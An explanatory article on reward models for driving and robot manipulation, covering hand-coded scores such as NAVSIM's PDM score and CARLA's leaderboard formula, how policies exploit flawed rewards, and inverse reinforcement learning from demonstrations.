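# Reward models learned from raw observations in driving and robot manipulation

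## What a reward model learned from raw observations is

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour. In driving and robot manipulation, it takes raw sensor data, mostly camera frames and sometimes lidar (which measures distance with laser light), often along with a written instruction. It outputs one or more numbers for how well the car or robot did. "Raw" means that nobody has first labelled the objects in the frames or measured where they are.

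The older way to get such a number is to write a formula for each task, which works well when a computer can measure what matters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a program can compute the distance to an object from known positions, but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. Learned reward models are meant to score both kinds of task from pictures alone, and to be reusable when the task changes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 such methods for robots, counting only those that build on large pretrained models.

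### A robot and a drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models using a task in which a robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used a physics simulator first and then a real arm. The task is simple enough to illustrate the basic definitions.

The *policy* is the program that chooses the robot's actions. At each step it takes the current observation and the instruction and outputs a motion or a short sequence of motions. It is written π(a | o, c), the probability of action a given observation o and instruction c. Because the policy samples actions from these probabilities, the same arm at the same cabinet may hook the handle on one attempt and slide off it on the next. Luo and colleagues started from a policy that opened the middle drawer in about 17 per cent of its attempts.

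A *trajectory* (also called a rollout or an episode) is one attempt, from the first frame to the last. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory tutorial, defines it as a sequence of states and actions. Work on reward models uses the term more loosely, and a trajectory there may also be a sequence of camera frames or a planned path that no car has driven yet.

A *reward* is a number r_t assigned to step t, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T. Many systems discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, so opening the drawer sooner gives a higher return.

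*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The robot tries the task many times, the reward scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high returns more likely. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce. Only the reward represents what the user wanted, so if the reward is flawed, a policy can become very good at earning high scores without doing what the user wanted.

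The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 at the end if the drawer is open and 0 if it is not. Luo and colleagues set the threshold for open at 54 millimetres. This reward is an *endpoint score*, a single number for the finished run. A policy that fails five times in six scores 0 on most attempts, and an arm that gripped the handle and lost it scores the same as one that never moved. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general criticism that a signal at the end cannot show whether an action advanced the task, did nothing or undid earlier work. A *dense reward*, which gives a score at every moment, can show this if the scores are right.

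### Observations, states and privileged information

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. An *observation* is the part of it that the sensors pick up. In the simulated cabinet, the state includes how far each drawer has slid and which surfaces are touching, while the observation is a picture. The gripper may hide the handle in that picture. Several states can also produce nearly the same picture. For example, a drawer open by 50 millimetres looks much like one open by 54, though only the second counts as a success. Researchers write o_t ~ p(o_t | s_t) to mean that the state s_t produces the observation o_t, possibly with some randomness.

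*Privileged information* is whatever a simulator or a human annotator can supply but the deployed sensors do not report directly. For driving, *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists the precise states of the car and of obstacles, lane geometry, time-to-collision (the seconds left before an impact if nobody changes course) and rule violations. A simulator stores these values, but a car on a real street has to estimate them. *RELACS* (Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues, 2025) argues for learning driving rewards largely because handcrafted ones typically need privileged information, and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robots in real-world use.

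A reward model learned from raw observations receives no privileged information as input, but such information can still be used to label its training data or to test it. One reward model that Luo and colleagues studied receives eight frames of each attempt. The researchers then check the outcome against joint and contact data from the simulator, which the model never receives. In *DriveReward*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), the driving model takes a camera image, but many of its training labels come from a rule-based simulator score that depends on maps and object positions.

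### The map from observations to scores

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, give a definition that fits most of the robot work:

R_θ(o_1, …, o_T; c) → (r_1, …, r_T)

Here o_t is the sensor data at step t. For a tabletop robot, this is typically images from a third-person camera and a wrist camera. T is the number of steps, and c is an instruction in ordinary language, such as "open the middle drawer". Each r_t is a real number that measures how well the behaviour fits the instruction, and it may account for progress, quality of execution and safety. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

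If the frames stay the same but "middle" in the instruction changes to "upper", the correct scores change completely. A model that ignored c would be scoring drawer-opening in general. The formula does not include the state s_t, so any effect of what the frames don't show on the score is guesswork. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own reward model, Robometer. It has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, and it may miss failures they cause until those failures become visible.

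Designers also choose how many frames to give the model. One image is quick to score but often ambiguous. If the instruction is to open the drawer and then close it, the first and last frames may be identical, so Zhang and colleagues treat progress as something that depends on history and may not be visible in any single image. A full recording resolves more of the ambiguity, but it exists only once the attempt is over. A common compromise is to score the frames so far, o_1 to o_t, afresh at each step. Robometer does this with eight frames, always including the first and the current one.

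Reward models for driving take different inputs. The model from Çakar and colleagues takes a video segment, with no instruction, and returns a single number. DriveReward, from Chen and colleagues, takes the front camera image, the car's velocity and acceleration, a navigation command such as "Turn left", and a planned trajectory. A video of an attempt, as in the drawer example, shows the outcome if the camera caught it, whereas DriveReward scores a path that the car has not driven, so the score concerns consequences that nobody has observed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) covers all these variants with a looser definition, a map from a context and a candidate to a score, where the candidate can be anything from a short burst of motion to an entire policy.

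### Four quantities under one name

Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that models sharing the name "reward" return quite different quantities as r_t. The four that matter most are success probability, task progress, preference and expected return.

In a drawer-opening task, an output of 0.5 from a model of *success probability* means an estimated 50% chance that the drawer is open by the task's standard. The same output from a model of *task progress* means that the job is half done, even if the drawer is certainly not open yet. Progress also needs a scale, which someone has to choose because it isn't a physical property of the scene. Depending on how the training data is labelled, the job could be half done when the drawer is halfway out or when the hand has closed on the handle.

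A *preference* is a comparison: which of two runs carries out the instruction better? Researchers commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each run has a utility u and

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))).

If u_A exceeds u_B by 1, the predicted chance that run A is the better one is 73 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing, and a high utility alone is not evidence that a drawer is open. This approach is attractive for labelling because, as Zhang and colleagues note, models can usually compare alternatives more reliably than they can assign absolute scores.

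*Expected return* is the average return from this moment on if a particular policy π continues the run. In reinforcement learning it is usually called the value, V^π. In *π∗0.6* (2025), for example, the company Physical Intelligence trains a value function alongside its robot policy. The value depends on the policy. With the drawer half open and the grip slipping, it is high for a policy that regrasps well and low for a clumsy one, even though the frames are identical.

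If the robot opens the drawer fully and then knocks it shut with time remaining, success probability should drop to zero and progress should return to about where it started. The run should lose a comparison with one that left the drawer open. Expected return may hardly change, because, as Liang, Lin and colleagues observe, it can stay high after a setback if recovery is likely. All four outputs would be correct, so anyone who confuses them will find errors where there are none and overlook some real ones.

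A single model can return several of these quantities. Robometer outputs progress and success at every frame, and also outputs a preference when it receives two videos.

### Four uses, and what each one needs

Training a policy is the most demanding use. In the notation of Tian and colleagues, the aim is to find policy parameters φ that maximise the expected value of R_θ over the runs that the policy produces. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues did this on a real arm with Robometer as the reward. Within 45 minutes the success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20 to 85 per cent, and people had only to reset the scene between attempts. (The test had 20 trials, so the exact figures are rough.)

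A system can also use the same kind of score to choose among candidate actions without changing the policy. It draws K action sequences from the policy, scores what each would lead to, and executes the highest-scoring one. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), the driving system DriveSTA selects from 64 candidate trajectories, each with eight positions at half-second intervals, covering four seconds of driving. Chen and colleagues tested DriveReward both as a training reward and as a selector.

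Before policy training, a reward model can also pick out the segments worth imitating from robot recordings, which often mix good attempts with bad ones and carry no labels. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to select 100 segments per task from such a collection. They then trained policies for two of the tasks, and the success rate averaged 4.5 times that of the best rival retrieval method.

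Monitoring means running the reward model while the robot works and raising an alarm when an attempt goes wrong. On 100 recorded attempts, 70 of them failures, Robometer had an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the next best model.

Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that choosing and filtering need only the correct order of whole runs. Doubling the scores of all 64 candidate trajectories, or adding 0.3 to each, leaves the same candidate on top. Such changes also don't affect which runs make up the best tenth of a dataset. This seems mostly right, but a filter that keeps every run above 0.8 depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order, and so does a choice between plans with uncertain outcomes. If one plan is certain to score 0.6 and another is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.1, the averages are 0.6 and 0.5,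 so the safe plan wins. Squaring all the scores preserves their order but changes the averages to 0.36 and 0.41, so the risky plan wins.

Monitoring needs a score that is correct at each moment. In the example of the drawer that the robot knocked shut, a model could hold its score at 1 until the final frame and then drop it to 0. This model would rank the finished run correctly, so it would be fine for filtering but useless as an alarm. Training on a dense reward also needs a correct score at each moment, because every r_t affects the policy. Errors matter more here than in monitoring, because training steers the policy toward whatever scores well, including behavior scored well by mistake. Training on an endpoint score alone does not require correct scores along the way, but it still depends on the scale of the scores, because expected return is an average, as in the example of the two plans.

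A reward model can be strong in one of these capabilities and weak in another. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested RoboReward, a vision-language model (VLM, a large model that takes images and text together) that grades runs from 1 to 5. It was among the best models at filtering whole runs, but the worst of the specialised models compared at detecting losses of progress.

Reward models learn their scores from several sources. Hand-coded formulas often supply the training labels, even though learned models are meant to replace them. The other sources are expert demonstrations and examples of success, the predictions of video models, mistakes staged in a driving simulator, logs of real driving, task progress in successful robot videos, and robot runs that failed or went badly.

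## Hand-coded rewards: how they are built and why they scale poorly

To build a hand-coded reward, people pick quantities that a computer can measure and decide how to combine them in a formula.

### The PDM score

The Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score, comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that tests driving systems on scenes recorded in real traffic. The system receives the sensor data once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then steers a simplified car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. From the result, a program computes five subscores and combines them:

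PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the exact rules:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car is to blame for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
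- TTC is 1 if the time-to-collision stays above 0.9 seconds throughout, and 0 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner estimates the car could safely cover. It runs from 0 to 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving, and 0 otherwise.

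Suppose the car is approaching a slow van. Plan A holds its speed and makes full progress, but comes within 0.9 seconds of hitting the van. Plan B brakes gently, keeps a safe gap and makes 60 per cent of the possible progress. Both plans are smooth, stay on the road and hit nothing.

Plan A: 1 × 1 × (5·0 + 5·1 + 2·1) / 12 = 7/12 ≈ 0.58

Plan B: 1 × 1 × (5·1 + 5·0.6 + 2·1) / 12 = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

Plan B scores higher, but it would score 0 if one corner of the car crossed the kerb, however much progress it made. The terms inside the brackets, by contrast, can offset one another. A car that could safely move off but stays at rest gets full marks for time-to-collision and comfort and none for progress, for a total of 7/12, the same as Plan A. Few passengers would call tailgating and never leaving equally good, but any such formula has to set a trade-off between caution and progress, and this is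 the one that equal weights of 5 imply.

### A reward for opening a drawer

A typical manipulation reward combines the distance to a target with a success condition. For the robot arm and the drawer, a first attempt might be

r_t = (1 − d_t) + 10·[x_t ≥ 54 mm]

where d_t is the distance in metres from the gripper to the handle, x_t is how far the drawer has slid out, and the square bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The distance term makes the reward dense, which helps because an untrained arm almost never opens the drawer by accident.

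With this formula, training can favour resting at the handle over opening the drawer. Suppose an attempt lasts at most 200 steps and ends as soon as the drawer is open. An arm that opens the drawer at step 50 collects at most 50 + 10 = 60, while one that moves to the handle and rests there until time runs out collects almost 200. Replacing (1 − d_t) with −d_t fixes this, because resting at the handle then earns about nothing per step and only opening the drawer earns the bonus of 10.

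Someone has to write a new reward by hand for each task. A reward for putting a cup in a drawer needs the distance from gripper to cup, a test for whether the gripper is holding the cup, the distance from cup to drawer, and a rule about the order of events. A reward for folding a towel is hard to write because it is unclear which distance to measure.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

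Flaws like the one in the drawer formula also occur in published work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied 10 of these closely, mostly by corresponding with their authors, and could calculate the relevant scores for 9. They proposed eight checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning sign.

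| Check | Problem | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for behaviour that should help, such as keeping to the lane centre, without a guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; of those 13, none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A run that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
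| Indifference point | The reward tolerates more risk than people would | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Policies learn bad behaviour because it pays | No catastrophic cases; one car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
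| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the reward or when a run ends | 9 of 10 papers |

The indifference point is the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score equally. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If the probability of a crash is q, driving scores 100(1 − q) − 10q on average, which reaches 0 at q = 100/110, or about 91 per cent. Under this reward, a car with a 90 per cent chance of crashing should set off, because driving scores 1 point on average. To make parking the better choice whenever the risk exceeds one in a million, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty to about 100 million points.

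A reward with these same numbers can fail the preference check. If the 100 points accrue evenly along the route, a car that is certain to crash halfway still earns 50 − 10 = 40, which is more than it would earn by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points of the nine rewards with human crash rates. Even under the most cautious reward, driving was still worthwhile for a policy that crashed 4,666 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this is not a fair standard.)

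Collision penalties are kept this light because a car that has not yet learned to drive crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, the first thing it learns is not to move. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested two baselines in the CARLA driving simulator whose only reward term was a collision penalty. The cars averaged about 0.4 km/h, had a route completion rate of 1 per cent and recorded no successful runs. A stationary car earns 0, the highest return that a collision-only reward allows, so these results do not show a failure of the learning algorithm.

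Knox and colleagues suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both seem sensible, though the second still requires someone to decide the true value.

### Trade-offs between terms

Driving involves many outcomes with no common unit. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking the law alone include fines, lost time and even prison. Designers usually give each outcome a weight and add them up, but a sum can miss what people care about. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before starting, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

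Multiplying terms, as the PDM score does, stops progress from compensating for a crash, but it also removes information about how serious a violation is. A plan that puts one wheel over the kerb and a plan that drives along the pavement both score 0, so a policy gets no credit for improving from driving on the pavement to clipping the kerb. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training directly on an extended PDM score, in which any of four violations sets the whole reward to zero, can make the learning signal sparse and training unstable.

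CARLA's public leaderboard shows how much the choice of formula matters. It ranks systems by a driving score, R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty for infractions. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j·n_j)

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is the severity of that type: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 100/1.7, or about 59. (Infraction scores of this kind can also serve as training labels for learned reward models.)

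Version 2.0 instead multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* listed a factor of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Entrants worked out that they could score higher by ending a run early, and CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 to stop this. Under the old rule, a car that hit one vehicle in every quarter of the route had 50 × 0.6² = 18 points at the halfway mark and only 100 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 13 at the end. Under the new rule, the same car has about 21 points at halfway and 26 at the end, so it scores higher by finishing. Stopping early can still raise the score in some cases. A car with a clean record after 60 per cent of the route has 60 points, but would finish with 59 if it hit one vehicle on the way.

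Policies can also learn to exploit such weaknesses during training, without any help from an entrant. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) retrained Roach, a popular planner whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than green, and some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. The trade-offs between reward terms also interfered with larger-scale training. Raising the number of samples per update from 256 to 1,024 reduced the driving score under the Roach reward from 34 to 2, because the policy got stuck collecting position and orientation rewards without driving.

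### Effort and privileged information

Designers typically settle these trade-offs by training a policy, watching it and changing the weights, so every round requires another training run. For GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, one full run takes about ten days on a data-centre GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Knox and colleagues also warn that weights tuned this way can overfit to the learning algorithm and length of training used.

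Most such formulas also need privileged information. The drawer reward uses the drawer's exact position, and the PDM score uses a detailed map and a labelled box around every object. Dauner and colleagues give the map only to the scoring program, not to the driving system. Nobody can compute the score from ordinary dashcam footage, so models such as DriveReward, from Chen and colleagues, are trained to predict it instead.

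The labels that do exist contain errors. Dauner and colleagues dropped a planned penalty for running red lights because the traffic-light labels so often wrongly indicated that the human driver had run one. They also removed scenes in which the human scored below 0.8, and these low scores often came from a misplaced box or an overestimate of the car's size. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), the second version of the benchmark ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This reduces false penalties but presumably also excuses some real violations.

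### Rules nobody wrote down

The original PDM score has no term for driving on the correct side of the road. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this omission with 42 pairs of plans. The plans in each pair matched in speed and the other scored properties, but one went against the direction of traffic. The wrong-way plans went against traffic for 8.8 metres on average, and the mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

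Such an omission matters more once a system trains on the score. Zhu and colleagues compared released versions of several planners before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller version of ReCogDrive trained on the PDM score, which rose from 0.863 to 0.905. However, its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802, and its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. NoRD, which trained on the same score, improved in both lane keeping and driving direction, but it started from a much lower PDM score, which left more room for everything to improve together.

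Even when a rule exists, it can be too coarse to help. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, only 0.14 per cent of plans failed the comfort check, so nearly every plan received the check's 2 points out of a total of 12. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of one planner's candidates tied for the top score, although some swerved more than others.

The obvious response is to add the missing rules. The extended score, as *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives it, is

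EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

with new terms for driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TL), lane keeping (LK) and a further measure of comfort (EC). This closes the wrong-way gap. Each new term also brings a weight or threshold to choose and a label to get right, and some judgements resist the treatment altogether. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the examples of whether a lane change is natural and whether a car yields at the right time.

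### Simple rewards and generated rewards

None of this means that a hand-coded reward has to be complicated. Having seen the Roach reward fail at scale, Jaeger and colleagues replaced it with

r_t = RC_t × ∏ p_t − T

Here RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. Each p_t is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a lesser fault, such as speeding. A major infraction ends the run, so the car loses the points left on the route. T also subtracts 1 point for a collision or for running a red light. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't earn extra by waiting at a green light.

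With small updates, this short formula did worse than Roach's reward, scoring 21 against 34. With larger updates it reached 38, and after 300 million samples the resulting planner, CaRL, scored 64 on a set of difficult CARLA routes, where the original Roach planner scored 22. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it had advance information about which hazards would appear. On nuPlan, a simulator based on real traffic recordings, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. These scores were the best among the learned planners and slightly below those of the best rule-based planner.

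CaRL's reward would still fail the preference check, because a car that crashes halfway earns about 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty T small so that a policy early in training is not punished for setting off. A competent policy that crashes mainly loses the points for the rest of the route, which are worth 50 at the halfway mark and almost nothing near the destination.

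The two groups disagree about what a reward is for. Knox and colleagues want it to express how bad a crash is compared with not driving. Jaeger and colleagues want the policy that earns the most reward to be the one that does best on the benchmark, and a run without infractions scores highest on both the reward and the benchmark. Their standard is easier to meet and may be enough when near-perfect driving is within reach. If the best available policy still crashes sometimes, the size of the crash penalty affects which policy earns the most reward, and CaRL's penalty is very small.

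Language models reduce the labour of writing rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write reward code from the one-line goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each round, the model wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five, and the researchers trained an agent on each. A vision-language model then picked the best agent by comparing them in pairs, and a person commented on the winner to guide the next round. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for a full-length run.

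They ran the procedure ten times. All ten final agents stayed within limits on contact with other cars and time off the track. The researchers had based these limits on GT Sophy's record. Three agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy, whose reward had been refined by experts over a long period. When a language model replaced the person giving comments, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. In Wasif and colleagues' driving tests, agents trained with the better of two rewards written by language models succeeded in 83 per cent of runs, against 73 per cent for the best hand-tuned sum, though results varied widely between training runs.

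Both approaches still depend on a simulator. CaRL's planner drives from a bird's-eye view drawn from ground-truth data, and its reward needs exact route progress, a record of every contact and the state of each traffic light. The planner must also be able to crash without harm while it collects hundreds of millions of samples. The code that GPT-4o wrote refers to game variables that the researchers had carefully labeled and explained, and each round trains five new agents.

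Ma and colleagues also measured how much the judging model relied on the game's internal data. With both data and video, it agreed with human experts on which of two agents was better 74 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (79 per cent). With video alone, which was all the experts had, its agreement fell to 63 per cent.

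## Rewards inferred from expert demonstrations and examples of success

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour, instead of relying on a hand-written formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that a common form of IRL is the same model as dynamic discrete choice, which economists have long used to infer what workers value from the jobs they accept.

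### Maximum-entropy IRL

Human experts are inconsistent, so an IRL method has to allow for demonstrations that fall short of the best possible. The maximum-entropy version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the probability of a trajectory τ grows exponentially with its return:

P(τ) = exp(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) / Z

Z sums this exponential over every possible trajectory with the same start and goal, so that the probabilities add up to 1. One extra point of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible.

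Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network as the reward and trained it with this objective. For each state s, the training signal on the reward is

μ_E(s) − μ_π(s)

where μ_E(s) is how often the expert visits the state and μ_π(s) is how often the policy implied by the current reward would visit it. Training therefore raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the policy, and lowers it where the policy goes more often than the expert.

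Suppose drivers can pass a tree on either side, and nine out of ten pass it on the left. If the two paths start with equal rewards, the model predicts an even split. The signal is then 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for places on the left and −0.4 for places on the right. It reaches zero when the model predicts that 90 per cent of drivers pass on the left, which happens when the left path's return exceeds the right's by ln 9, or about 2.2.

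In each update, the network computes a reward for every state, and a planner finds the policy that this reward implies. The program then calculates how often that policy would visit each state, and backpropagation adjusts the network to bring those frequencies closer to the ones in the expert demonstrations. Solving a new planning problem at every update is practical on a grid of ten thousand cells, but much harder for an arm with seven joints.

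### From lidar scans to a cost map

The 2015 experiments used small synthetic problems. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) applied the method to real driving. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart along walkways and cycle paths in Milton Keynes, England. The researchers took over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each from more than 120 km of driving, and kept 5 per cent for testing.

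A program projected measurements from two lidar scanners onto a grid of 25 by 25 metres, with cells 25 centimetres wide. For each cell, it recorded the mean height, the variance in height and whether any scan had reached the cell. Nobody labelled kerbs, trees or bollards. A convolutional network turned these three layers of data into a cost for each cell (a reward with the sign reversed), and a planner could then search for the path with the lowest total cost.

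The researchers compared their learned cost maps with the hand-made one already in use on their vehicles. The hand-made map treated cells with a large variance in height as obstacles, widened each obstacle by the radius of the cart, and ruled out any cell the lidar had not seen. They set thresholds strict enough to reject every path in a set of artificial collisions. At that setting, the hand-made map also rejected 44 per cent of the paths that people had driven, while the best learned map rejected 21 per cent. The results depended heavily on the choice of network, and another of the three they tried rejected every path.

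The learned map was also less affected by a badly mounted sensor. A lidar tilt error of as little as one degree can make distant flat ground look uneven. On misaligned data, the hand-made map rejected 97 per cent of the driven paths and the learned map 53 per cent. People had driven over the ground that looked uneven, so training gave it a low penalty.

The learned costs were still blurred around obstacles, which Wulfmeier and colleagues attributed to people driving mostly along the middle of paths. The map also covered only static surroundings. Wulfmeier later acknowledged in *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* that the planning step used only the sensor data from the start of each trajectory, which limits the method where people and vehicles are moving.

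### Why demonstrations leave the reward undetermined

More driving of the same kind would probably not have sharpened the edges much, because the demonstrations contain little information about places that experts avoid. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour doesn't identify a reward. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The same behaviour can also be optimal under two substantively different rewards.

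Maximum-entropy IRL deals with the first two, since a constant reward predicts aimless behaviour and a doubled reward predicts more consistent behaviour. The third is harder. In a simple example, a road has three states side by side: lane, kerb and pavement. At each step the car stays put or moves to a neighbouring state, and it receives the reward of the state where it ends up. In all fifty demonstrations, each two steps long, the car starts in the lane and stays there.

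| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 | 1 |
| Kerb | −5 | −5 |
| Pavement | −10 | 2 |
| Return for staying in the lane | 2 | 2 |
| Return for crossing to the pavement | −15 | −3 |
| Predicted share of runs that stay in the lane | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Best plan for a car already on the kerb | Return to the lane | Drive on the pavement |

Both rewards explain the demonstrations, and under the maximum-entropy formula the fifty runs are only about 1.4 times as likely under A as under B. But if a car skids onto the kerb with two steps left, the policy implied by A returns to the lane, while the one implied by B continues along the pavement. Training does little to correct B because the signal on the pavement's reward is the expert's rate of visiting the pavement minus the policy's. The expert never goes there and the policy implied by B does so in only 0.7 per cent of runs, so the signal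 is 0 − 0.007 = −0.007.

A neural network must still score the pavement, based on whatever the pavement's features resemble. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), which also learns costs from lidar, warns that networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters can be confidently wrong about terrain that vehicles rarely visit.

A different ambiguity would remain even if the expert visited every state. Take reward A, add 5 points whenever the car moves onto the kerb, and subtract 5 when it moves off again or when the run ends there. Every run that starts in the lane has the same return as before, so no demonstration can distinguish the two rewards. Yet the score at the moment of mounting the kerb has changed from −5 to 0. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the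 rewards that fit a given policy π:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ·E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and ν is any function of time and state that equals zero at the end. Each choice of ν gives a different reward but exactly the same behaviour, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a dense reward with a correct score at every moment.

The choice among these rewards matters when the reward has to score other drivers, or the same driver after a skid. If the aim is only to reproduce the expert in the same surroundings, any of them will do. Better statistics don't remove the problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But they measure each error by how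 strongly it affects the predicted behaviour, so a large mistake about the pavement would barely count.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers commonly respond by adding assumptions until only one reward fits. Economists often assume that they already know the reward of one action in every state. Researchers can also collect more varied demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity, and studies how to choose them. In the three-state example, if ice sometimes pushed the car onto the kerb, the expert would have to show what to do there. It is reasonable to arrange this in a simulator, but not on a public road.

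### Marking paths the robot should not take

A person can also say that driving on the pavement is bad without anyone having to do it. *CREStE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgments to train a navigation system for a small wheeled robot. An image encoder, trained with the help of large pretrained vision models, turns camera and lidar data into a bird's-eye map of features. A much smaller network, with the same design as the one in *Watch This*, converts the map into rewards. The training data included only three hours of expert driving.

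The researchers first train the reward on the expert demonstrations alone. They then plan paths with it and look for scenes where the plan departs from what the expert did. For each such scene, a program shifts a few points along the expert's path at random and plans new routes through them. A person looks at the camera image and marks the routes that the robot should not take. These counterfactual trajectories go into another round of training, and the cycle repeats until the reward matches the person's preferences. (Other methods generate the bad driving in a simulator, or have people rank imperfect demonstrations.)

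The objective extends ordinary IRL by one term:

min over π, max over r: J_E(r) − [α·J_S(r) + (1 − α)·J_π(r)]

J_E, J_S and J_π are the expected returns of the expert's paths, the marked paths and the current policy. The reward network is trained to make the expert's return exceed the weighted average of the other two, while the policy is trained to raise its own return. With α = 0 this is standard learning from an expert, and with α = 1 only the comparison between good and bad paths remains.

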